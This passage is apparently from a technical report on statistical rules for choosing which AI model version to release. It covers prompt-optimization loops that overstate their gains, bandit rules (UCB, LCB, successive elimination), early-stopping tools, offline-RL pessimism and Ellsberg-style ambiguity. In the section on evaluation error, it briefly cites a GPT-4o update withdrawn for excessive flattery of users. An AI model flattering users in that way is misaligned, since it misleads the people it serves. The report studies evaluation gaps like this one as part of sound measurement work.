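| Model and task | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items | Greedy gain | Bayesian gate gain | Confirmation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, question types | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
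| 1.5B, bank messages | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −2.3 |
| 7B, question types | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −4.3 | 1.1 |

The overstatement was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. Neither the Bayesian gate nor the confirmation test beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The gate finished 2.1 points behind on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead, and the test finished 1.6 points behind, with a standard error of 1.2. Using 256 items with greedy acceptance raised the gains on question types to 24.2 and 20.4 points but made no clear difference on the other two tasks, and it required sixteen times as much evaluation.

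The overstatement also appeared with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, when its loops started from an already good instruction. With 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on question types and 11.7 on bank messages, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and latest instructions on items never used for selection. With 64 such items, this removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, using a tenth of the loop's normal evaluation budget.

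### Why the Bayesian gate did not help

The gate did work on single decisions. Hu and Tang replayed decisions from the runs in which they had scored every version, using a fresh draw of 16 items each time. Greedy acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the gate raised it by 0.28. The gate did better mainly because it accepted fewer changes. It accepted a change in 8 per cent of decisions, compared with 44 per cent for greedy acceptance, but more than half of the accepted changes were harmful under both rules.

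Reusing the same items throughout a run may also make greedy acceptance stricter. A version that wins partly by luck keeps its inflated score in later rounds, and the next version has to beat that score on the same items. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. With 16 items, the measured gains of changes accepted after an earlier success were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's model predicted for fresh items. In a small exploratory trial of three runs per method, drawing new items every round doubled the number of accepted changes and reduced the final gain from 21.3 points to 14.4. If lock-in already acts as a threshold, adding a second one will reject more of the useful changes. Hu and Tang did not isolate this mechanism, so it remains a possible explanation.

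Rejecting changes hurt results on question types, where the first rewrite usually helped a great deal. Hu and Tang also tried a standard significance test, which with 16 items accepted only three changes in 16 runs on that task. Using it lost 7.4 points of gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. The confirmation test had a related weakness because it had only eight items for choosing and eight for confirming.

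The gate's prior may also have been wrong. The gate did worst on mathematics, where its prior came from a single pilot run. Being too strict doesn't explain that result, because the gate accepted 15 changes there, almost as many as the 16 accepted by greedy acceptance. More generally, the threshold formula maximises the expected gain from one decision without accounting for how that decision affects the versions the model proposes next.

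Other studies are more favourable to strict acceptance. *PACE* (2026) proposes a test that limits the chance of accepting any one useless change, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes greedy loops that lose their early gains in later rounds. Hu and Tang saw a loss of 5.4 points in three exploratory runs on bank messages, but only 0.6 points (standard error 0.7) in the eight planned runs.

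Wang and colleagues report the strongest contrary result. Their gate counts the items a change fixes and the items it breaks, and accepts the change only if the fixes reliably outnumber the breakages. In its simplest form, the gate would accept a change with eight fixes and no breakages but reject one with five fixes and three breakages. It finished with a higher score than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models. Wang and colleagues tuned the gate's strictness on separate data, whereas Hu and Tang fixed their significance test at 5 per cent for whole runs. The studies also used different models, tasks and kinds of change, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrary results.

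A comparison of final versions can also miss harm from intermediate versions, which users experience if the developer releases every accepted version. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) tested 30 prompt-editing loops that checked only the average score. In 13 of them, some version lost a category of task while the average rose, and none of these losses was visible in the final version. No category was lost in 30 runs that also required each category to stay close to its starting level or its best level so far. Comparing each version only with the one before it gives weaker protection, because small losses can add up. If each change may lower a category's score by 3 points, ten accepted changes could lower it by 30.

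## When does it pay to favour the candidate we know least about?

In the example, the UCB rule selects D, the candidate with the fewest test items. D's posterior mean is 80.1, so a developer who follows the rule should expect a result 2.2 points worse than from releasing C. Statisticians devised the rule for repeated choices, where accepting an early loss like this can yield information that improves later choices.

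### Where the rule comes from

*Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) considers a doctor who has several treatments of unknown effectiveness and a long sequence of patients. From each patient, the doctor learns only about the treatment that patient received. If the doctor always gives the treatment with the best average so far, a few unlucky results can make the best treatment look poor. The doctor then stops using it and gets no new results to correct the mistake. Overrating a poor treatment does less damage, because the doctor keeps giving it and its average falls.

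Their rule uses this difference. The leader is the treatment with the highest average among those the doctor has tried often enough, and the treatments take turns being compared with it. The doctor gives the treatment being compared if the upper confidence bound on its average effect is at least as high as the leader's average, and otherwise gives the leader. A treatment's upper bound tends to fall as its own results accumulate, but it rises slowly as the total number of patients grows, so the doctor never permanently abandons a treatment.

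Lai and Robbins judged rules by cumulative regret, the total shortfall from not always choosing the best option. They proved that any rule that does well whatever the true values are must keep trying each inferior option. For normally distributed outcomes with standard deviation σ, an option that is worse by Δ needs about

2σ² ln n / Δ²

tries in n choices when n is large. Suppose σ is 40 points, about right for a task that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the option is 3 points worse. The formula gives about 4,900 tries in the first million choices, and only about 250 more in the second million. Their rule achieves this minimum in the long run.

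The version most used today is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. For outcomes between 0 and 1, it tries each option once and then always picks the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is option i's average so far, nᵢ is its number of tries and n is the total number of choices so far. A worse option can win only if the best option has been unusually unlucky, the worse option has been unusually lucky, or the worse option's bonus (the square-root term) is still more than half the gap between them. The first two become rare as n grows. The third ends after 8 ln n / Δ² tries. Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1 picks each worse option at most that many times on average, plus about 4.

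The same correction would happen in the example if testing continued. If D kept scoring 81 per cent, its upper bound would fall below B's 93 after about 19 more items, and the rule would test B next.

### Testing repeats, but the release may not

If the developer cannot withdraw D after releasing it, D's results arrive too late to change the decision. Publishing a model's weights is an example, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Some harms, such as a leak of customers' data, remain even if the developer later withdraws the system. The developer also learns nothing from faults that users do not notice or report.

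Choosing what to test next does repeat, but it differs from the doctor's problem. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts trials of treatments for a severe disease with tests of a face cream. A poor treatment harms the patients in the trial, so results during the trial matter. The maker of a cream tries several formulas and sells one, so only the quality of that one matters. An AI developer running an offline evaluation is in the cream maker's position, because a wrong answer on a test item harms nobody and testing a bad candidate costs about as much as testing a good one.

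This changes how the developer should divide the test items. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the stronger a method's guarantee on cumulative regret during testing, the weaker its best possible guarantee on the regret of the final choice. UCB tests apparently poor candidates so rarely that the results may never reveal that one of them was unlucky. With an even split, the expected regret of the final choice falls exponentially as the number of items grows, but with UCB it falls no faster than a power of that number. This comparison applies when the number of items is large. In their analysis and simulations, UCB could still do better than an even split when the number was small or moderate.

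### What more information is worth

Before choosing a candidate to investigate, the developer can calculate the value of information, which is how much learning something before release would raise the expected true value of the released system. With no more testing, the developer releases C and expects 82.4. If it first learned B's true value, it would release B whenever that value was above 82.4 and C otherwise. The expected gain from learning B's true value is the amount by which B exceeds 82.4, counted as zero when B falls short, averaged over B's posterior distribution.

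For a candidate that trails the leader by g and has posterior standard deviation σ, this average is

σ·φ(g/σ) − g·Φ(−g/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −z. B trails C by 0.56 points and has a standard deviation of 2.4, so the value is 0.93 − 0.23 = 0.70 points. For C, g is its lead over the runners-up, because bad news about C would make the developer switch to one of them.

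Learning a true value exactly would take an unlimited test. For a limited test, the same formula applies, but σ is the standard deviation of the change the test would make to the posterior mean. Testing B on eighty more items would reduce its posterior variance from 5.76 to 4.24. The difference, 1.52, is the variance of the change in B's posterior mean, so σ is 1.23.

| Candidate | Gap to C (for C, its lead) | Posterior standard deviation | Value of learning its true value | Value of 80 more items |
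|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.56 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.56 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| D | 2.24 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

D is the most uncertain candidate but not the best one to investigate. Its true value has only a 21 per cent chance of exceeding C's expected value, compared with 41 per cent for B's, so learning it would probably not change the developer's decision. Learning D's true value would be as useful as learning B's only if D had scored about 91 instead of 81.

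The answer depends on the prior's standard deviation. If it were above about 12.5 points instead of 3, D would become the best candidate to investigate, because its true value could plausibly be far above its score. UCB relies on a similar assumption when it adds two full standard errors to D's raw score. If the developer instead adds two posterior standard deviations to each posterior mean, B comes first with 86.6, followed by C with 86.2 and D with 85.7.

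The figure of 0.70 is also an upper limit on the value of any further testing of B alone. If the loss from delay would be greater than that, the developer should release C now. These figures assume that the test has no systematic error.

### Learning from a limited release

The case for trying an uncertain candidate is much stronger when the release can be reversed. Suppose the developer can change systems every month, and a month of use reveals the true value of whichever candidate is in use. Starting with D instead of C loses 2.24 points in the first month. After that, the developer keeps D if its true value is above 82.4 and switches to C if not, which gains an average of 0.34 points a month, so recovering the first month's loss takes seven more months. Starting with B loses 0.56 points and then gains an average of 0.70 a month, so recovery takes only one more month.

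Giving the uncertain candidate to fewer users reduces the loss. If 5 per cent of users provide the same information, a month's trial of D loses 0.11 points averaged over all users, and a trial of B loses 0.03. The trial also measures performance in actual use, so it can reveal systematic error that the original test missed. This calculation assumes that a bad month does no lasting damage.

### Dropping candidates during testing

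Successive elimination is a way to divide test items without a prior. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, describe it in these steps:

1. Give every remaining candidate one new item.
2. Calculate each candidate's average and put a margin α on either side of it.
3. Drop any candidate whose interval lies entirely below the leader's.
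4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

After t rounds with k candidates, α = √(ln(c·k·t²/δ)/t), where scores run from 0 to 1, c is a constant above 4 and δ is the acceptable chance of dropping the best candidate. The t² term widens the intervals to allow for checking them after every round. The number of items needed to drop a candidate is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is its gap to the best candidate, so dropping a candidate 12 points behind takes about a sixteenth as many items as dropping one 3 points behind.

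The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, which makes it very cautious. With four candidates, a δ of 5 per cent and 1,476 items each, elimination would drop only candidates trailing by more than 23 points. Even with much narrower intervals of two standard errors, B and D would each need about 1,400 items before a steady 4-point gap separated them. Checking such narrow intervals after every item would also give the best candidate many chances to be dropped through bad luck.

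A related method, Successive Rejects, suits a developer with a fixed number of test items. It splits testing into phases and drops the worst-scoring candidate at the end of each. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), its performance is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) tested elimination on a choice between checkpoints. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned arithmetic in 39 training runs, each with nine checkpoints. Every answer had a free but biased score, half of which depended on whether the model copied a suggested answer that was right only 30 per cent of the time. Checking whether an answer was correct used part of a limited budget.

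Wang compared four ways of choosing a checkpoint. The first used only the free scores. The second spread the checks evenly and averaged the checked answers. The third also spread them evenly but used a doubly robust estimator, which starts from the average free score and corrects it by the average error found in the checked answers. The fourth used the same kind of correction with successive elimination. The table gives the average regret in percentage points.

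| Checks in total | Free scores only | Even, checked answers only | Even, doubly robust | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12.88 | 6.77 | 2.83 | 3.19 |
| 128 | 12.88 | 3.70 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| 256 | 12.88 | 2.04 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 512 | 12.88 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 1,024 | 12.88 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Elimination did slightly worse at every budget than the doubly robust estimator with checks spread evenly, probably because the budgets were too small for elimination to work. With 64 checks, each checkpoint gets about seven, and the confidence intervals Wang used are wider than the range of possible scores, so no checkpoint can be ruled out. At small budgets, the choice of estimator mattered much more than how the checks were divided. At 1,024 checks, the plain average of checked answers did best. This was a secondary analysis of one small model, so it does not show that elimination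 would fail with more candidates or larger gaps between them.

### Stopping when a score is precise enough

A developer can also use fewer test items by ending a candidate's test early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that does this. As results arrive, optstop calculates a range that should contain the candidate's true average on such items with 97 per cent probability, called a 97 per cent credible interval. In the reported tests, it stopped once this interval was less than 5 points wide, and it can also stop if the interval is no longer shrinking. When a model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, the tool multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target, because a single rare success may be what the evaluators are looking for.

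Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, nearly all with 200 items and ten attempts at each. The full evaluation ran every time, and the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 81 per cent of the attempts on average. The saving averaged 73 per cent for pass-or-fail scoring, 75 per cent for ratings from 0 to 10 and 95 per cent for continuous scores, which carry more information per attempt. Stopping early would have changed the score by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

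A developer who planned one attempt per item would save less, because there would be fewer attempts to cut. The intervals may also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass-or-fail scoring, intervals meant to contain the true value 94 per cent of the time contained it only about 80 per cent of the time. AISI recommends trying the tool on completed evaluations before using it to stop live ones.

The tool measures how precise each score is, not whether more testing could change the release decision. By a simple normal approximation, A would have reached the 5-point target after about 1,100 items, freeing roughly 360 of its 1,476. Using those items on B would be worth about half a point. But D would also need about 1,160 items to reach the same target, even though it is unlikely to be the best candidate.

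## Does penalising poorly tested candidates lead to better choices?

Once testing ends, the developer has to choose using the results it has, which cover only 24 items for D. The LCB rule penalises wide error ranges, so it selects A. The rule makes the developer less likely to release a candidate that scored well by luck, but it can also reject the best candidate because that candidate had too little testing. Which effect matters more depends mainly on whether the good candidates are the well-tested ones.

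### Learning from a fixed record

The theory behind LCB comes largely from offline reinforcement learning, where a system must choose a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) from a fixed record, without trying anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical treatment, recommendation systems and online education as uses. Accurate simulations of patients or students are hard to build, and experimenting on real ones could harm them.

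The main difficulty is coverage, or how much of the record is relevant to each policy. Suppose a hospital has records of thousands of patients who took one drug and only five who took another, all of whom recovered. A learner that compares averages will prefer the second drug. Comparing averages is reliable only if the record covers every policy being compared, which Jiang and Xie call all-policy coverage. Pessimistic methods, such as LCB, need good coverage of only one good policy.

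A release decision is the simplest case of offline learning, with one situation and one choice. Each candidate is a policy, and its coverage is the number of test items it has attempted. The developer has an advantage over most offline learners because it has run every candidate at least a few times.

Without such runs, a learner can estimate how well a new policy would perform from records of an old one, by giving more weight to the records that the new policy is more likely to produce. If the new policy is up to twice as likely to take the recorded action at each step, a 20-step record can need a weight as high as 2²⁰, or about a million. The number of records needed can grow in the same proportion. A developer would face this problem when predicting a new agent's performance from an old agent's logs.

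### The LCB guarantee

Let hᵢ = c·sᵢ be half the width of candidate i's interval, and suppose every true value lies inside its interval, xᵢ ± hᵢ. Let a be the candidate that LCB selects and t the one with the highest true value. Then

θ_t − θ_a ≤ θ_t − (x_a − h_a)

≤ θ_t − (x_t − h_t)

≤ 2h_t.

The first line holds because a's true value is at least its lower bound. The second holds because LCB selected a, so t's lower bound cannot be higher than a's. The third holds because t's true value is at most x_t + h_t. Xiao and colleagues regard the result as folklore and note that proofs about UCB use the same logic.

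The regret is therefore at most the width of the best candidate's interval, however poorly the developer tested the others. If B is the best candidate, cutting D's test from 24 items to 5 would not change this limit.

By similar steps, the plug-in rule's regret is at most h_t + h_p, where p is the candidate it selects, and UCB's is at most 2h_u, where u is the candidate it selects. Both limits grow with the width of the selected candidate's interval, and a wide interval makes a candidate more likely to be selected under either rule.

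The LCB proof also works with any other candidate j in place of t, so θ_a ≥ θⱼ − 2hⱼ. LCB's choice therefore cannot be much worse than any well-tested candidate, even if the best candidate has had almost no testing.

### How loose the guarantee is

Under LCB with c = 2, the developer releases A. The table shows the 2h_t limit for each candidate that might be the best, and the largest regret still possible after the developer sees the scores. All figures are in percentage points.

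| If the best candidate is | Limit from the guarantee | Largest regret possible given the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 13 |
| C | 10 | 9 |
| D | 32 | 17 |

The last column is calculated directly from the intervals. For instance, B's true value is at most 93 and A's is at least 80, so B exceeds A by at most 13. The developer does not know which candidate is best, so it can rely only on the largest figure, 17.

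The expected regret is far smaller. Given these scores and the example's prior, the best of the four candidates has an expected true value of 83.8 (by numerical integration), so the expected regret is 2.0 points for A and 1.4 for C.

The intervals may also miss the true values. If the errors are independent, all four two-standard-error intervals are correct at once only 83 per cent of the time. Raising this to 95 per cent requires a c of about 2.5, which increases every limit in the middle column by a quarter.

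Very small tests cause a further problem. A candidate that passes its only test item has an estimated standard error of √(1 × 0/1) = 0, so an LCB rule based on that formula would apply no penalty and select it. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* avoids this with a penalty that depends only on the number of items. For scores between 0 and 1, it is

√(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)),

where k is the number of candidates and δ is the acceptable chance that any interval fails. With δ at 5 per cent, the penalties are 4.1 points for A, 17.8 for B, 10.9 for C and 32.5 for D. LCB still selects A, but the limits on regret are more than twice as large.

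Neither kind of penalty covers systematic error. If A's items were unusually easy and raised its score by 3 points, its lower bound should be 77 instead of 80, and C's lower bound of 79 would be the highest.

### The case for pessimism

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, argue that overestimates do more damage than underestimates. They prove that the regret from choosing the option with the highest estimate is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option is not greatly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if no option is greatly overestimated. A penalty reduces overestimates but worsens underestimates, which is worthwhile if at least one good option has a small penalty.

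They expect the problem to be severe in practice, because most tasks have many bad policies, few good ones and too little data to cover them all. An overestimated policy that gets chosen will then usually be a bad one. This reasoning applies better to a developer choosing among thousands of software-generated prompts than to one choosing among four finalists that have passed earlier checks.

Their analysis allows partial pessimism, with the penalty multiplied by a number α between 0 and 1. For a choice like the developer's, the limit on regret is at most

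(1 + α)·h_t + (1 − α)·h_max,

where h_max is the largest half-width of any candidate. If C is the best candidate, this falls from 21 points with no penalty to 10 with the full penalty. Buckman and colleagues say that the best α generally lies between the extremes. The limit itself never rises as α increases, so a reason for stopping short of 1 has to come from something other than the worst case, such as average performance. In the example, the developer would release B with α below a third, C with α between one and two thirds, and A above that.

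Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the harm to the optimizer's curse, which they call spurious correlation. With a large enough penalty, the upper bound on regret no longer includes this effect and depends only on the uncertainty about the best option.

The guarantee extends to decisions made in several steps, where the regret is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path that the best policy would follow. When rewards and changes of situation depend linearly on known features, provably no method can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee is harder to apply to neural networks because, as Jiang and Xie point out, reliable uncertainty estimates are difficult to obtain there, and the proof does not hold for a common substitute. A developer comparing average test scores does not have this difficulty in estimating uncertainty.

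The *Bridging* paper gives a simple example of the harm. The best option always yields a reward of 0.5, and each of the others yields 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the record has hundreds of trials of the best option and one trial of each of ten others. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the ten yielded 1, in which case the plug-in rule selects an option worth half as much as the best. More trials of the best option would not help. LCB's average regret, by contrast, falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the record.

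The same paper finds that when more than half of the record concerns the best option, choosing the option with the most data works better than LCB, because that rule's average regret falls exponentially as the record grows. LCB gets closer to this rule as its penalty increases, but no single penalty works best both in this case and when the best option makes up less of the record.

In medical records, the amount of data on a treatment may be a sign of its quality, because doctors tend to prescribe what they believe works. The number of items a candidate was tested on is a less reliable sign. If the developer stops testing versions that look weak, the most-tested candidate is probably a good one. But A may have 1,476 items only because it is the oldest version, and D may have 24 because it was finished just before the deadline.

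### Why no rule is always best

Xiao and colleagues challenged the view that theory favours pessimism by proving that UCB, plug-in and LCB rules are all nearly minimax optimal, provided the penalty or bonus is not too large. That is, each rule's average regret under the least favourable true values is close to the lowest that any rule can achieve, up to a constant multiple and a factor that grows slowly with the number of candidates and test items.

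An example with two candidates shows why. Suppose the developer knows that A's true value is 82, while D's is either 90 or 74 and its score has a standard error of 8. The table shows each rule's average regret over repeated tests of D, with c set to 2.

| Rule | Selects D if it scores above | Regret if D's true value is 90 | Regret if D's true value is 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB | 98 | 6.7 | 0.01 |
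| Plug-in | 82 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| UCB | 66 | 0.01 | 6.7 |

LCB does badly when the poorly tested candidate is good, and UCB does badly when it is weak. Every rule's worst-case regret is proportional to D's standard error, so four times as many test items would halve it. The theorem compares only how regret scales, so it does not show that the rules are equally good. If D could have any true value, the worst-case regret would be about 8.4 points for LCB and UCB and 1.4 for the plug-in rule.

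For repeated choices, Lai and Robbins found a benchmark that one rule can match in the long run whatever the true values are. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no such rule exists for a single choice from fixed data. For every rule, there is some set of true values on which a different nearly minimax-optimal rule has lower regret, and the ratio between their regrets has no upper limit as the data grow. This ratio is a strict measure, however, because it can be large even when the difference in regret is small. If D's true value is 74, the plug-in rule's regret is more than 100 times LCB's but only 1.3 points higher.

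### When each rule wins

Xiao and colleagues simulated choices among 100 options. The lower confidence bound (LCB) rule did best when one good option, either the best or the tenth best, had most of the data and the others shared the rest evenly. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule did best when the best option, or all of the ten best, had very little data and the rest had much more.

When there were two options and one was always better tested, LCB and UCB each did best in half of the cases. When a random half or quarter of the options were well tested, the share of cases in which LCB did best quickly approached 100 per cent as the number of options grew.

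LCB wins more often partly because it needs only one good option to be well tested, whereas UCB needs all the bad options to be well tested so that it can rule them out. If two of four candidates are well tested, only one of the six possible pairs consists of the two worst. LCB's limit on regret is lower than UCB's in at least the other five. But these comparisons count how often each rule wins, not by how much, and they assume that testing is unrelated to quality. A developer whose newest versions are usually both the best and the least tested is closer to the cases where UCB won.

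Xiao and colleagues also found a criterion that favours LCB. It divides a rule's regret by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if the best option were already known. Large regret therefore counts for less when the best option has little data. LCB is nearly optimal by this measure, whereas UCB and the plug-in rule can do arbitrarily badly. In the example, a developer using the criterion would excuse itself for missing D if D were the best, but not for missing A if A were the best. Xiao and colleagues present this result as describing what pessimism achieves, and it does not show that every developer should adopt the criterion.

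Jiang and Xie add that analysts should generally judge a method by the objective it was designed for. LCB is a form of maximin, which aims for the highest guaranteed value, but Xiao and colleagues judged it by regret. A developer that has promised customers a minimum level of performance may care more about the guaranteed value than about regret.

### Average performance and equal testing

Average regret is a third way to compare the rules. Suppose the developer repeatedly receives four new candidates whose true values follow the example's prior, and tests them with the same standard errors as before (1, 4, 2.5 and 8 points). The averages below are calculated from the normal distributions of the scores and true values.

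| Rule | Average regret, in points |
|---|---|
| Highest posterior mean | 0.9 |
| LCB with c = 1 | 1.1 |
| Plug-in | 1.3 |
| LCB with c = 2 | 1.4 |
| UCB with c = 2 | 2.3 |

A penalty of one standard error led to better choices than the raw scores, but a penalty of two was slightly worse than none. The posterior mean does best because the calculation assumes its prior is correct. For poorly tested candidates, the posterior mean pulls low scores up and high scores down, whereas the lower confidence bound (LCB) lowers every score. LCB has the practical advantage of needing no prior, although the developer still has to choose c, the number of standard errors to subtract.

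If the candidates have equal standard errors, all these rules, whether optimistic or pessimistic, select the same candidate (for the posterior mean, assuming the candidates share a prior).

Testing the candidates equally also gives better results here. The four candidates attempted 1,795 items in total. If the developer had given each about 449, the standard errors would all have been about 1.8 points, and the average regret would have been 0.4 under any of these rules, less than half that of the best rule with uneven testing.

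Candidates tested on the same items can still have different standard errors when the developer measures their gains over the current system. Suppose two candidates and the current system all attempt the same 400 items. The first candidate passes 28 items that the current system failed and fails 12 that it passed, a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 1.6. The second fixes 94 and breaks 66, a gain of 7 points with a standard error of 3.1. The second gain is less certain because that candidate's results differ from the current system's on 160 items, compared with 40 for the first. With c at 2, the lower bounds are 0.9 and 0.7 points, so LCB selects the first candidate despite its smaller measured gain.

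### Choosing from a safe set

Lawrence, Kalinsky and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, propose a compromise between LCB and the plug-in rule. They observe that minimising an upper bound on a model's error, the counterpart of LCB, can heavily favour models that resemble a reference model. Their method has three steps, written here for scores where higher is better:

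1. Subtract γ·hᵢ from each score, where γ is at least 1, and take the highest result as the threshold.
2. Keep every candidate whose ordinary lower bound, xᵢ − hᵢ, is at least the threshold. These form the safe set.
3. Release the candidate with the highest raw score in the safe set.

If γ is 1, only the candidate with the highest lower bound remains, apart from ties, so the method is the same as LCB. A larger γ lowers the threshold, so more candidates remain and the choice moves closer to the plug-in rule.

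With the four original candidates, c = 2 and γ = 2, the threshold is 82 − 2 × 2 = 78. A and C have lower bounds of 80 and 79, so they form the safe set, and the developer releases C because it has the higher score. B is excluded because its lower bound is 77. The developer still releases C for any γ from 1.5 up to 2.5, after which B enters the safe set and is released instead.

The guarantee becomes weaker as γ increases. If r is the released candidate and all the intervals hold, then for every candidate j

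θ_r ≥ x_r − h_r ≥ xⱼ − γhⱼ ≥ θⱼ − (1 + γ)hⱼ.

The second inequality holds because r passed the threshold, which is at least xⱼ − γhⱼ for every j. With γ at 2, regret is therefore at most three half-widths of the best candidate's interval instead of two. In return, the method can release a candidate with a higher score and a slightly lower guarantee.

In the original method, the scores are differences from a reference model, which could be the system already in use. The reference therefore scores zero, so the threshold is never below zero, and a candidate enters the safe set only if its lower bound shows it is at least as good as the reference. In the 400-item comparison above, both candidates pass this test. With γ at 2, the developer would release the second, whose measured gain is 7 points. Jiang and Xie describe a related approach that selects the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement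 over a reference.

Lawrence and colleagues developed the method mainly for choosing training settings by a loss that has no upper limit, where a few extreme results can badly distort the plug-in rule's choice. This risk is smaller for pass rates, which lie between 0 and 100 per cent. The researchers tested the method on image classifiers trained with few examples and on prompts for getting Google's Gemini model to count shapes, and found that it can reduce overfitting to small validation sets.

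### Penalising uncertainty about bad outcomes

A developer may care about more than average performance. If answers are rated from 0 to 100, two candidates can have the same average even though one gives terrible answers more often. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can measure this difference, for example by averaging only the worst tenth of each candidate's ratings.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) extends LCB to CVaR and other risk measures. The method uses past data to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under each policy, calculates a lower confidence bound on the risk measure, and selects the policy with the highest bound. It applies to policies that choose an action for each situation, such as one that sends each user's request to one of several models.

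As with average reward, the regret guarantee requires good coverage of only the best policy, and the limit on regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Wan and colleagues conclude that using a risk measure adds no statistical difficulty. This is true of the rate at which the limit shrinks, but the limit itself is larger. An error in the estimated distribution can affect the average of the worst tenth of outcomes ten times as much as it affects the overall average, so by this bound a developer would need 100 times as much data to guarantee the same precision.

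## What if the error in an evaluation has no known probability?

The developer can use the standard errors of A, B, C and D to calculate how often luck with the test items would mislead it. A test like B's gives a score at least 5 points too high about 11 per cent of the time. The developer cannot similarly calculate the chance that the test overstates B by 5 points because users' requests will differ from the test items. *OWE-Bench* and METR measured gaps that averaged 18 and 24 points, but on other tests and other models. Some gaps involve qualities that the test does not cover, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

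A developer with records of many earlier releases could estimate how large such gaps usually are and treat them as one more random error. Without those records, it faces ambiguity.

### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg introduced the term "ambiguity" in 1961. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes his best-known thought experiment. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player chooses a bet, draws one ball and wins $100 if the bet succeeds.

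| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 |
| 2 | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No single probability distribution fits both preferences. Someone who prefers betting on red to betting on black must think red is more likely. Adding yellow to both bets raises their chances of winning by the same amount, so that person should also prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

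The usual choices break the sure-thing principle, an axiom in Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice. The principle requires people comparing two options to ignore any state in which both give the same result. Yellow is such a state, because bets 1 and 2 both lose on it and bets 3 and 4 both win. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy this and his other axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single prior.

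Ellsberg thought that ambiguity depended partly on whether sources of information agree. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) describe entering the details of a 70-year-old male smoker into five online calculators, which estimated his ten-year risk of heart disease at anywhere from 25 to 53 per cent. The calculators' designers had to choose which data, variables and statistical methods to use. Teams predicting a candidate system's performance in use would have to make similar choices, and could disagree as widely.

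### Wald's maximin

Maximin, which Abraham Wald proposed for statistical decisions, needs no probabilities. Its result depends on Θ, the set of states the developer considers possible. If Θ contains every conceivable state, each candidate might fail every task its users set. All four then have a worst case of zero, and the rule cannot rank them. The current system has a known value above zero, so the developer would never replace it.

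Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, make the same point with two urns, one holding 99 black balls and 1 white, the other 1 black and 99 white. A bet on black could lose with either urn, so maximin ranks the two bets equally.

Limiting Θ to the candidates' confidence intervals makes the rule usable, because maximin then becomes the LCB rule. The developer can also subtract an allowance βᵢ for the most that the test might overstate candidate i, which gives

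xᵢ − c·sᵢ − βᵢ.

Equal allowances leave the ranking unchanged, although they may favour keeping the current system. A small difference between allowances can change the ranking. A's lower bound is only 1 point above C's, so C wins if A's allowance exceeds C's by more than 1 point.

Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz generalised maximin by giving the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. With confidence intervals, a candidate's value becomes

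xᵢ + (1 − 2α)·c·sᵢ.

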